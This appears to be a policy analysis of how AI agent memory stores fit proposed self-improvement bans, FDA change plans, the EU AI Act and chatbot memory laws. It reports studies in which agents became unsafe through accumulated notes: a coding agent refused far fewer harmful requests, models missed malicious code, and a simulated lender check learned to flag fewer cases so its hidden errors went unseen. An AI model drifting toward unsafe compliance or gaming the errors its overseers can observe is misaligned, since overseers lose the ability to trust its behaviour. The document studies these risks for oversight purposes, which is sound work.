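A company could have another AI read the memory store, and experiments with code give some idea of how well this might work. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and gave models the text of each project to turn into a tool. The best of six models rejected only 7 per cent of the 371 samples. When the researchers told it to check whether a project was safe, it rejected 69 per cent. In later tests by Liu and colleagues, a similar reminder reduced Gemini 3 Pro's acceptance rate from 95 to 3 per cent, but Kimi K2 still accepted 87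 per cent. All the malicious code was in the text the models were given, but most missed it unless told to look, and some missed it even then.

### Memory in unreadable formats

Even a text-based memory store can be hard to inspect in full. Liu and colleagues found that OpenClaw agents kept what they had learned in six places: the context, new text files, logs, changes to Python code, the SOUL file and skill files. An inspector who opened only the memory folder would miss most of them. A requirement to make memory inspectable would have to cover every place an agent can save something that affects its later behaviour.

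Memory stored as numbers is a more serious obstacle to inspection, but embeddings don't cause this problem in the systems that Zhao and colleagues tested for faithfulness. Those systems used embeddings only to search and gave the model the retrieved entries as text, so an inspector can read each entry. She can't tell from the embedding when the agent will retrieve an entry, so she has to run the search on sample requests to find out.

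A developer could instead feed stored numbers directly into the model. For example, a harness could discard a note's text and keep only the intermediate results that the transformer saved while reading it. It could also use a generator to turn each note into a small adapter, then delete the note. In both cases the main model's weights would stay frozen, so the system would still count as learning outside them. But the supervisor could no longer read the refund rule, correct the amount or usefully compare two versions. She could still delete a file or restore an old copy, but she wouldn't know what she was removing or restoring.

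An exemption that relies on readability should therefore specify what the model receives. It could require every stored lesson to reach the model as text, or to run as code that an engineer can open. Requiring only a readable copy would be weaker, because the copy might not match the numbers the model uses.

### What testing has to add

Readable memory gives people good control over individual facts and procedures. They can correct the refund limit, remove a customer's address and find out when a bad entry arrived. This advantage over weights justifies treating notes more leniently. But finding nothing wrong in an agent's store doesn't justify leaving the agent alone, since several of these agents became unsafe with stores that would have passed such a review.

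The missing evidence has to come from running the agent with its current memory. A tester could send it harmful requests, ordinary requests and requests where the best-rated past action would be wrong, then send the same requests to the same model with an empty store. Because the weights are frozen, a consistent difference between the two sets of responses must come from the memory or another part of the harness that has changed. The test needs ordinary requests because, without them, an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

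The set of requests has to be fairly large. If an agent responds unsafely to one harmful request in ten, a test with ten such requests has a 35 per cent chance of finding no unsafe responses. With 100 requests, the chance is about 0.003 per cent. Tests also have to continue after release, because the service agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment would have passed at round 50 and failed at round 60. The schedule could depend on how many entries the agent has added, so that busier agents face more tests. A change of model should also trigger a test, given how differently models respond to the same entries.

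If an agent fails, readable memory becomes useful again. The tester can remove half of the entries, repeat the test and continue with whichever half causes the failure. If a single entry is responsible, about ten rounds will find it among 1,000. If many entries cause the harm together, this search may fail, and the safest response is to restore the last version of the store that passed. The developer can do that only if it has kept dated copies, so an exemption should require them. Restoring an old copy also removes any useful lessons the agent has learned since, and it won't recover refunds the agent has already paid.

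## How medical device rules and the EU AI Act treat learning after release

Exempting agent memory on condition of repeated testing would have precedents. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize a medical device together with a plan for changing it after release. The European Union's AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk AI systems. Unlike the proposed bans on self-improvement, both regimes allow for change in a system. Their treatment of a change depends on whether the maker foresaw and tested it, so both could apply to a note in a memory store as well as to new weights.

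### Change plans for medical devices

The FDA reviews most medical devices that pose more than a small risk before companies can sell them. The riskiest need full premarket approval. A device similar to one already on the market can go through an easier process called 510(k), and a new kind of device with a lower risk can use one called De Novo. A significant change to the device later usually requires another submission, which works better for devices that rarely change, such as hip implants, than for software that its maker expects to improve every few months.

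A predetermined change control plan reduces the number of submissions. The maker describes future changes in advance, and FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance for AI-enabled devices, recommends that a plan contain three things:

- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
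- an assessment of their impact

The maker can then carry out the planned changes without asking the FDA again. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change to a device with full approval generally requires a supplement to the original application, but not if the change is consistent with the plan and the device remains safe and effective. Plans also contain performance requirements and rules about labelling or notification. The guidance covers all three routes to market. It includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

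Software is called locked if it gives the same result for the same input until its maker releases an update. Continuously learning software changes its results through use, without a release. An agent with a frozen model and a growing memory store is not a locked device, even though its model is locked, because the same request may retrieve different notes in June than it did in May, and the answer may change with them. Anyone who examines only the model will miss this.

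A plan can make software that learns during use work much like software that is fixed at release. Under the plan, the maker collects proposed notes without letting the device use them, tests them as a batch, and releases a new version of the note store if the batch passes. The device uses the same notes between releases.

### A diagnostic assistant whose notes grow

Suppose a company sells an assistant that helps doctors find pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its model never changes, but for each X-ray the harness retrieves reference notes, such as "On portable scanners, a blurred lower edge is often caused by movement." The company wants to add notes as doctors confirm or correct the assistant's findings. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so the company would have no authorized product of this kind to copy.

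The first part of its plan could limit new notes to lessons about pneumonia from cases where a later scan or laboratory test settled the diagnosis. The second part could describe a monthly test on 2,000 X-rays, 400 of which show pneumonia. A new version of the store would pass only if neither the share of pneumonia cases it finds nor the share of healthy patients it clears falls by more than one percentage point. The third part would cover risks, such as the search retrieving a note about portable scanners for an X-ray from a fixed one.

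The current version finds 368 of the 400 cases (92 per cent) and clears 1,440 of the 1,600 healthy patients (90 per cent). In June the company tests 50 new notes. With them, the assistant finds 376 cases but clears only 1,392 healthy patients (87 per cent). The batch fails, although it would have caught eight more cases of pneumonia. The engineers discover that one note about faint shadows causes most of the additional false alarms. Without that note, the assistant finds 374 cases and clears 1,432 healthy patients, so the other 49 notes pass.

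If the company removes notes until a batch passes, it may end up with notes that suit only those 2,000 X-rays. The plan should therefore reserve some X-rays for a final check.

Under this imaginary plan, the company could make some changes alone and would probably need FDA's review for others.

| Change | New submission? |
|---|---|
| A note about pneumonia that passes the monthly test | No |
| A note that teaches the assistant to find rib fractures | Yes, because the device is not for finding fractures |
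| A new method of searching the notes | Yes, unless the company adds it to the plan |
| A note that takes effect as soon as the assistant writes it | Yes, because it skips the test |
| A newer model that reads the same notes | Yes, because the plan covers only notes |

The company must also decide which hospitals receive each note. If a note goes to every hospital, the test has to include X-rays from a range of hospitals, since advice that is right for one scanner can be wrong for another. If each hospital has its own notes, the company has to test each hospital's version separately. With 40 hospitals and monthly releases, that would be 480 versions a year. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, point out that two copies of what appears to be the same system can behave differently across sites because of local data or different update schedules. A doctor who worked at two of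 the hospitals could get different answers for the same X-ray. A plan that did not specify which notes were local would not give FDA enough information to judge their impact.

### FDA's questions about generative AI

The 2025 guidance applies to AI-enabled devices in general. In August 2026, FDA's device centre published a discussion paper on generative AI-enabled devices. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper's premise is that these devices can accept open-ended inputs, give variable outputs, and evolve through changes to "models, prompts, retrieval strategies, guardrails, and other components".

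The list includes retrieval alongside the model as a source of change, so a company that altered how its assistant searches for notes could hardly claim that the device was unchanged just because the weights were the same. It is less clear whether changes to the notes themselves count. A retrieval strategy is the method of choosing what the model reads, and that method can stay fixed while the store of notes doubles in size. "Other components" is broad enough to include the store, but FDA may not have had growing stores in mind.

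The paper consists largely of questions, so it doesn't settle the matter. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 of them, including some on monitoring after release and agentic systems. According to the FDA announcement, the paper also outlines a way of testing devices inspired by how physicians train and qualify. A device would first undergo benchmark tests and then clinical confirmation of its performance. The comparison suits an assistant that keeps notes, since doctors also go on learning after they qualify, and an examination on the first day wouldn't cover what the assistant learned later.

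FDA is taking comments on its discussion paper until 19 October 2026. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the paper is not even draft guidance and that formal policy could be months or years away. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI-enabled devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, it made policy through its decisions on individual devices, including the first change control plans. The first company to propose a plan for a growing set of notes may therefore influence how FDA treats such notes more than any general statement does.

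### The provisions of the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to far more than medicine, but most of its duties concern only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of such a product, or if it is intended for use in a listed field such as education or the administration of justice. Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping.

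These duties would not normally apply to the shop's refund agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists customer-service agents that process refunds among those with mainly transparency and data-protection obligations. The same agent would become high-risk if the shop used it in credit or insurance decisions. A note about approval codes that needs no assessment under the Act when used for refunds may therefore need one when used for those decisions, even if its text and storage are unchanged.

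Four provisions bear on learning after release. The first is the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1), which includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Nannini and colleagues read this as covering accumulated memory as well as adjustment to feedback. Because of the word "may", a system that never adapts can also meet the definition. Accumulating memory doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk.

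Article 3(23) matters more, because it defines the substantial modification that makes a new conformity assessment necessary. The definition covers changes after release and has this structure:

substantial modification = unforeseen change AND (compliance affected OR intended purpose changed)

A change is unforeseen if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment. Both halves of the condition have to be true. If the X-ray assistant saved an unplanned note that did not affect its accuracy or its compliance with any other requirement, only the first half would be true. The definition doesn't mention weights, and it covers changes to the "AI system", which for an agent includes everything around the model.

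Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's change plans. Ferrario and Hatherley give the example of periodic retraining where the provider has defined in advance which updates are allowed and how performance may shift. A provider could describe monthly additions to a set of notes in the same way.

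Article 15(4) also requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Suppose the X-ray assistant wrongly clears a patient, nobody orders a second scan, and the harness saves the case as an example of a healthy chest. The next similar patient is then more likely to get the same wrong answer. This is a feedback loop in the ordinary sense of the term, even though no weights have changed.

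Most of these duties do not apply yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that EU lawmakers have delayed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products under other EU safety laws. The delay came through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026. Providers therefore have some time to decide what to write about memory in their documentation. Nannini and colleagues found that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents or on behaviour that changes while a system is running.

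### Why a compute test can't register memory

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language model inside an agent. When one company builds an agent on another's model, the Act applies to both the model and the system, which may have different providers. A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified model and take on duties for it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this depends on how much training compute the modification uses.

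A test based on training compute cannot detect changes in an agent's memory, because saving notes takes no training compute, however many are saved. The agent does use computing power to write and read them, but that is inference. The result is therefore zero whether the store is empty, contains refund rules, or contains a library of skills that lets a cheap model do the work of an expensive one.

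Even changes to the weights, if small, barely count toward the Act's compute threshold. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and training the refund adapter would take about 1/550,000 of that. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues has the same gap, because it also measures training.

The compute test's blind spot is less serious in the Act than in the treaty draft, because the Act's rules for high-risk systems can still cover what the test misses. A hospital supplier that loads a thousand notes into an assistant may have substantially modified a system, even though it doesn't become the provider of a new model. The gap is widest when an agent doing a job that isn't high-risk becomes much more capable through memory. The provider of the underlying model may have to assess systemic risks, including those from agents, but it will usually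 know nothing about a customer's memory store. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents worsen such information imbalances between model providers, system providers and the companies that use the systems.

### Is a growing store a change to the system?

Two papers published a week apart in 2026 give conflicting accounts of memory. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) review official and corporate descriptions of AI agents and object to those that say agents learn. A guide from the New South Wales government, for example, describes agents that adapt continuously through learning and have a memory that helps them improve. Osmond and Jego reply that a typical agent has a frozen model, and that its memory is either a log of earlier interactions that software copies into the context or text that the software retrieves from a database. They don't count either as learning, because the model's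 parameters stay the same.

They fear that this vocabulary will lead to bad law. If a statute required a new certificate or impact assessment whenever an agent "learned", a company might have to repeat the process even when "the system has not changed at all". Regulators might also neglect the developer's decisions about what to store, what the search brings up and what the model should do with the results.

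A support agent that looks things up in a fixed manual doesn't need to be recertified after every lookup, because the text in its context changes between requests but the system stays the same. If the agent adds to its own store, however, its answer to an identical request can change from one month to the next because of what it has saved. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested, for example, refused far fewer harmful requests once it had notes from ordinary work. Users could infer little about that agent's current safety from a certificate issued before it had any notes.

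Their claim also conflicts with another of their arguments. Osmond and Jego criticize the Act for rigidly separating those who provide a system from those who deploy it. They describe a company that takes someone else's model, puts it in a program that lets it act repeatedly, and connects it to a live database. The company has fundamentally altered the system's agency, they write, but it hasn't changed the weights. If a new program and a database connection can transform a system while its weights stay frozen, we can't conclude from frozen weights that a system with a year of new notes is unchanged.

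Nannini and colleagues partly agree. They note that retrieval doesn't modify a model's weights or architecture, and they class it as anticipated behaviour, not a substantial modification. Their reason is different, though. Retrieval qualifies only if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it and assessed its risks. Retraining on users' data after release may count as a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee it. They consider unplanned drift the hardest case, such as when an agent discovers new ways to use its tools or builds up memory across sessions until the memory changes how it operates.

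| What happens after release | Osmond and Jego | Nannini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up a fixed manual | No change | No modification if foreseen and tested |
| The agent adds notes within limits the provider assessed | No change | Probably no modification |
| Notes shift the agent's behaviour in ways nobody foresaw | No change | Possible substantial modification |
| The provider retrains the model on users' data without having planned to | A change, since the weights differ | Possible substantial modification |

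The second reading fits the Act better, because Article 3(23) concerns changes to the system and depends on whether they were foreseen and what effects they have. The list of relevant changes that Ferrario and Hatherley draw from the Act also supports this reading. It includes new software libraries, interfaces and oversight procedures, all of which a provider can change without retraining anything.

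Under the first reading, saving notes isn't learning, so Articles 15(4) and 43(4), which apply to systems that continue to learn, would not cover an agent that changes only by saving notes. Its provider would have no duty under Article 15(4) to control feedback loops, but it also couldn't rely on Article 43(4), the provision that most directly protects it, for planned changes to the store of notes. The provider could still argue under Article 3(23) that it had foreseen the notes.

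Nannini and colleagues don't say how far a memory must shift an agent's behaviour to count as a substantial modification, and they acknowledge that nobody can measure such a modification without a clear record of the agent's state. They recommend saving dated versions of the agent's tools, memory and policies, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassessing it when the difference exceeds a set limit. They also conclude that providers can't currently place a high-risk agent on the EU market if they can't trace how its behaviour drifts. They reached that conclusion before the Omnibus was adopted, so for now it is better read as a warning about the rules that begin in December 2027.

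Ferrario and Hatherley suggest that such a limit could be based on performance levels. Before release, the provider chooses measures such as accuracy and robustness and divides the possible values into levels. In their simplest example, accuracy is the only measure and the top level starts at 0.9. An assistant whose accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.91 after new notes would stay in the top level, while a fall to 0.89 would call for action. Small fluctuations within a level don't trigger a reassessment, but a value close to a boundary could still cross it by chance.

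Ferrario and Hatherley are mainly concerned with changes that stay inside the limits. Doctors learn over time when to trust an assistant. If new notes make it more cautious about one group of patients, a doctor may misjudge its warnings even though its overall accuracy has hardly changed. Ferrario and Hatherley want providers to disclose changes large enough to affect how people rely on the system, but not every change, because users would then stop reading the notices. Notes have an advantage over retraining here, since "the assistant has 12 new notes on portable scanners" means more to a doctor than a report that some weights have changed.

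### A credit-screening system that may change only its harness

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) turns the idea of pre-determined change into a working design for lenders' agents and measures how well its admission gate performs. The agents may rewrite their instructions, the logic of their tool calls and the way they combine standard checks, but not the model's weights. Akhtyamov argues that a supervisor can review a change to the harness as a named edit with a cause and a test result, and can reverse it by restoring the old version, whereas a change of weights doesn't break down into named edits.

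Every proposed edit goes through the gate, which writes a record before the edit takes effect. The gate's log also includes rejected edits. Each record contains a code calculated from the previous one, so removing or reordering records would break the chain.

The experiment simulated how a lender screens people and companies for legal and reputational risk. Each case had an alert, such as a negative news report or a political connection, and a chain of company ownership. Under the old rule, the system flagged a case if the alert was of a listed type and the stake in the first layer of the chain was at least 25 per cent. Partway through, the supervisor's interpretation changed in one of three ways. The threshold rose, some types of alert stopped counting, or the system had to multiply the stakes along the whole chain. For example, the old rule flagged a case with stakes of 40 and 50 per cent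 because it counted only the 40 per cent, but multiplying the stakes gives 20 per cent, which clears the case.

All three changes made the old harness flag too many cases. The system then searched for a fix, first by adjusting a single setting and, if that failed repeatedly, by replacing the whole check with another from a small library.

An edit had to pass two tests on past cases. Suppose it aims to reduce false alarms. Let n be the number of cases that should be cleared, b the number of those that the edit corrects, and c the number that it newly gets wrong. The improvement is

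g = (b − c)/n

and the first test requires the lower end of its 95 per cent confidence interval to be above zero:

g − 1.96 · √( (b + c)/n² − (b − c)²/n³ ) > 0

The second test covers every past case the current harness handles correctly, including those it rightly flags. The edit must not cause errors in more than 0.5 per cent of these cases.

One rejection shows why both tests are necessary. The system proposed to stop flagging cases because of formal designations, one of the five alert types. Among 4,561 cases that should have been cleared, the edit removed 287 false alarms and added 4, so g was 6.2 per cent (interval 5.5 to 6.9) and the edit easily passed the first test. But it reduced false alarms mainly by no longer raising an important kind of alarm, and 864 of the 6,696 cases that the current harness got right, or 12.9 per cent, would have become wrong.

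Over 90 runs, the system proposed 7,449 edits and the gate admitted 144. The gate rejected 5,640 because they brought no clear improvement and 1,665 because they introduced errors in too many cases that had been correct. None of the 144 increased errors on a second set of past cases not used by the gate. Akhtyamov then replaced the gate with a simpler check that admitted any edit that reduced visible errors in recent work. That check admitted 550 edits, and 309 of them were harmful.

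The table shows the results for medium-sized rule changes. Each cell gives the rate of false alarms followed by the rate of missed flags.

| Change in the rule | Old harness | With the gate | With the simpler check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher ownership threshold | 28.0% / 1.9% | 1.9% / 1.9% | 1.9% / 1.9% |
| Fewer types of alert count | 36.9% / 1.8% | 2.0% / 1.8% | 2.0% / 79.7% |
| Stakes multiplied along the chain | 27.4% / 1.9% | 2.0% / 1.9% | 2.0% / 32.7% |

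Judged only by false alarms, both versions would have looked equally good. They differed because the lender's analysts in the simulation reviewed every flagged case but only 5 per cent of cleared ones, so they noticed nearly all false alarms and few missed flags. A system that learned from visible errors could therefore improve its record by flagging fewer cases. Article 15(4) addresses this kind of loop, in which a system's own decisions determine which mistakes it later learns about. The X-ray assistant has the same problem if doctors order further tests only for patients it flags.

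The gate also needs up-to-date answers to test against. When Akhtyamov left the past cases labelled under the old rule, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 instances of the exactly correct edit. Someone has to write the new rule as a program and use it to relabel the old cases, and the system would adapt to any mistake in that program. Akhtyamov claims only that the search for edits is autonomous, since people decide the rule that the edits must satisfy. A medical change plan would have the same problem whenever doctors revised the criteria for a diagnosis.

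The limit can also be too strict. When the rule on ownership chains changed the most, the gate repeatedly rejected the correct replacement because random errors in the simulation pushed it over the 0.5 per cent limit. The system recovered in only 5 of 10 runs. With a limit of 1 per cent, it recovered in all 10 and still admitted nothing harmful. If a regulator had approved the 0.5 per cent limit in advance, the system would have been stuck with the limit that caused these failures.

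These tests evaluate the gate but provide little evidence about real agents, because a fixed program with random errors stood in for the agent, another program picked edits at random from a list, and the library already contained the right check. The contrast with the simpler check is more informative than the clean record on the second set of cases, which Akhtyamov admits is weak evidence because those cases came from the same source as the first set and had the same labels.

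The AI Act classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so a design like this would face the obligations that apply from December 2027. Akhtyamov argues that the design fits Article 43(4) because a provider could write the permitted edits, the library and the gate's formula into the technical documentation before release. No supervisor has reviewed that argument. The design also lacks the bias monitoring that the Act requires. US bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI, so American lenders have no official template for such changes.

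The argument is harder to extend to notes. Akhtyamov's system could reach only a limited set of harnesses, whose instructions never exceeded 253 characters, and an assessor could examine the options in advance. An agent that writes its own notes can produce almost any text. Its provider could still fix in advance what the notes may cover, what evidence must support them and which tests they must pass, as in the plan for the X-ray assistant. But an assessor might not accept this as pre-determined, because it describes a procedure for making changes rather than the changes themselves. Akhtyamov plans to have a language model propose the edits next, which would show whether the gate still works when the proposals are free text.

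## Consumer chatbot memory

Memory is a standard feature of consumer chatbots. OpenAI applies it to hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, according to *Dreaming*, its account of how the feature has developed. A ban on self-improving AI that covered stored notes would affect these users first, so consumer chatbots are the obvious candidate for an exemption.

### What the chatbots store

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 with saved memories, short entries that ChatGPT wrote mainly when a user told it to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that goes through past chats and writes memories without being asked. The 2026 version also revises entries as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" changes to the past tense after the trip. ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

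Anthropic extended Claude's memory to all free and paid users in March 2026, Syracuse University told its staff and students. At first, Claude condensed a user's chats into a single summary, updated every 24 hours. It now saves separate topics during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Subscribers can also have Claude search their old chats. These searches use retrieval-augmented generation and appear to the user as tool calls.

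Google's Gemini could recall past chats from February 2025 (Citron, 2025, *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*). Users had to ask it to do so until August 2025, when it began to pick up details and preferences by itself, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’* (2025). In January 2026 Google let subscribers connect Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search to Gemini. One person's emails and photos often exceed the million tokens that Gemini 3 can read at once, so the software selects and condenses what seems relevant, which Google calls "context packing".

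The three products have similar switches but differ in what users can see and delete. The last two columns of this table draw on Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can read and edit | A summary that may omit details, or a list of entries in the older version | Every saved topic | A summary, and any instructions the user has saved |
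| Effect of deleting a chat | A saved memory made from it remains | Entries made from it remain | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise answers |
| Chats that add nothing to memory | Temporary | Incognito | Temporary |
| Training on personal accounts | Chats and remembered information, if "Improve the model for everyone" is on | Chats, if the user allows it or a safety review flags them | Saved activity, if "Keep activity" is on |

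These differences matter for any exemption that depends on people being able to read what an AI has stored. A Claude user can open each topic and see the whole entry. A ChatGPT user sees a high-level view, and the list of sources under an answer may not show everything that shaped it. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a subject but leaves the original chat or file in place. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where it first came up and any other copy. Google describes a similar problem with connected apps. If a user deletes a chat but leaves Gmail connected, Gemini may pick up the same fact from an email.

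### One preference from start to finish

OpenAI gives "I'm vegetarian" as an example of a preference that ChatGPT should follow in later chats. Suppose a user mentions this in March while asking for a restaurant near her office. The remark is in the model's context, so ChatGPT suggests places with vegetarian dishes. Later, the background process records the preference from the chat. In June, she opens a new chat and asks for a week of lunches to prepare at home. The software selects the preference as relevant and supplies it to the model, which proposes five lunches without meat.

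If she has left the training setting on, OpenAI may also use the March chat to improve a future model. The table shows whether each step would count as self-improvement under the three kinds of definition in the proposed bans.

| Step | By mechanism | By capability | By autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| She states the preference | No | No | No |
| The background process records it | No, the weights stay the same | No | Yes, if read literally |
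| The software puts it into a new context | No | No | Only as part of the same process |
| The model proposes lunches without meat | No | No, it could already do this | Only as a result of the earlier steps |
| OpenAI trains a model on the chat | Yes | Depends on the rest of the data | No, people decide to train |

OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's memory has improved, but its results don't contradict the capability column. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, between 2025 and 2026 the company's scores rose from 67.9 to 82.8 per cent for factual recall, from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent for adherence to preferences, and from 52.2 to 75.1 per cent for accuracy over time. These scores come from OpenAI's own tests of a memory system that its engineers redesigned. They don't show that ChatGPT got better through its own experience,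 or that it did anything it couldn't have done if the user had typed the facts in again.

Whether the user could have retyped the remembered information is a reasonable test for small memories. The vegetarian would have got the same lunches by adding three words to her request, so the memory saved her some effort but gave the model no new ability. The test offers less reassurance when a user has ten years of emails and files, because nobody could find and retype the relevant parts for every question. At that scale, memory might let an assistant complete projects that it would otherwise fail. The added ability would still mostly concern that user's affairs and fall far short of the broad human-level performance that Sanders and Casar's proposal would prohibit.

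Of the three tests, the feature plausibly fails only autonomy, and it has become more likely to fail that test over time. In 2024, ChatGPT usually saved a memory just after a user asked it to. Today all three chatbots can save details without a request, and the user may not look at the entry until much later, if at all. A ban on systems that "autonomously self-improve", the wording of the Pro-Human declaration, would have left most of the original feature alone but might cover the current version because users no longer have to ask, even though the stored preference is the same.

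### Laws that already mention memory

Some laws on chatbots do use memory as a criterion. New York was the first US state to regulate companion chatbots, according to Pluribus News, and its law took effect in November 2025. The text, in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by doing three things:

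- retaining information from earlier sessions, and the user's preferences, to personalise the interaction and encourage further use
- asking emotional questions that the user didn't prompt
- keeping up a dialogue about matters personal to the user

The law joins the three conditions with "and", so a chatbot that only remembers its users is not a companion. The law also excludes customer-service systems, tools for employees, and systems that are "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so it doesn't cover the shop's refund agent, however much the agent remembers. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT meets the first condition, but whether it meets the other two depends on how it talks to people and how its developer markets it.

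The law's duties show that its drafters wanted to protect users, especially those at risk of suicide or self-harm, rather than stop chatbots from becoming more capable. Counsel Stack's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2026) records that an operator must have a protocol for detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The operator must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not communicating with a human. Violations carry penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. The definition includes memory because a chatbot that forgot everything could not easily keep up the appearance of a relationship.

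California's AI companion law, SB 243, addresses concerns similar to those in New York's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, the main difference in enforcement is that Californians can sue operators themselves, while in New York only the attorney general can seek penalties.

A second New York measure restricts memory directly. Legislators passed it in June 2026 and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). It is meant to keep children from forming emotional attachments to chatbots, which the New York State Senate links to "tragic outcomes". The Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would bar operators from offering minors several features, including the use of information about a user's health, well-being or personal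 matters that the chatbot acquired "more than twelve hours previously or in any previous user session". The act would apply from January 2027.

This bill covers far more products than the 2025 law, because its definition includes any generative AI that converses in natural language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It would also affect many adults, because an operator could offer the listed features only after using an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. OpenAI would have to stop ChatGPT from using an adult's personal details from earlier chats until the company had checked her age. It is unclear whether being vegetarian counts as a personal matter. If it does, a 15-year-old vegetarian would have to mention it again in every session.

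The bill's wording is useful to anyone drafting a rule on agent memory. It restricts the use of information rather than its storage, so an operator could keep the entry as long as the chatbot didn't act on it. It also applies wherever the information is stored. A company could not escape the rule by training a personal detail into an adapter and deleting the note, since the chatbot would still be using what it had learned in an earlier session. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

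However, neither New York text would work as a ban on self-improvement. A coding agent that got better every week by saving scripts would comply with both, provided it saved nothing personal and didn't act like a friend.

### A gate on what enters memory

The bill intervenes when a chatbot uses a memory. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proposes intervening earlier, when information passes from a conversation into memory. Its prototype, FENCE, lets users choose which kinds of information to keep out of memory. The proposal is a software design, but the paper also calls for shared policies on what AI should not remember.

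Researchers surveyed 146 chatbot users to find out what people want forgotten. The users described 179 occasions when they had told a chatbot something and later regretted that it might remember. The researchers sorted these into 15 categories. Some are familiar from privacy law, such as health and finances, but others are not, such as negative self-image and tensions with colleagues or friends. Sensitivity also varied within a category. A user might be happy for a chatbot to remember that she works in technology but not that she is looking for another job.

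FENCE protects all 15 categories unless the user changes the settings. A language model classifies each conversation, and if it finds a protected subject, the whole conversation stays out of memory. The chatbot can still use the information to answer in that conversation, which disappears after 24 hours by default. The user can override this for a single chat. Existing temporary chats offer similar protection, but only to people who realise before they start that they will say something sensitive.

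In a test, 15 people each worked through the same invented situation twice, once with FENCE and once with only the usual controls for finding and deleting memories afterwards. They found FENCE more usable and trustworthy, and had a clearer idea of what the system would remember when using it. The evidence is thin, since the sessions lasted about an hour and nobody used the system in daily life. The survey included only people who had already wanted a chatbot to forget something, so it can't show how common that wish is.

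A short test might not reveal that blocking whole conversations can also discard useful information. If the vegetarian mentioned her diet while asking about a blood test, FENCE would protect the health information but lose her dietary preference. Anthropic's gate works on individual topics. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics, and it never saves immigration status or criminal history, even if the user asks.

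Both gates sort information by subject. A rule about self-improvement could do the same, but it would need a completely different list of subjects. None of FENCE's 15 categories concerns methods of work, so it would block a remark about feeling lonely but allow a note on how to train a language model with less computing power. FENCE also does not cover what a provider does with chats in training, so it would not prevent lessons from moving into weights.

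### The case for a consumer exemption

A ban on self-improving AI could simply exempt the memory of consumer chatbots, and there are good reasons to do so. The stored information is mostly about one person, who supplied it and can usually correct it or switch the feature off. The main dangers of chatbot memory are loss of privacy and emotional dependence, and a law on self-improvement is poorly suited to addressing either. Enforcing the ban against this feature would annoy a great many people and do almost nothing to slow the development of dangerous AI.

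The objection is that consumer chatbots now do more than chat. Anthropic uses one memory for both Claude's chats and Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who explains once in a chat how her team defines its metrics. Cowork then uses those definitions in every quarterly presentation it builds, which makes the memory closer to a working method than to a personal preference such as a taste in food.

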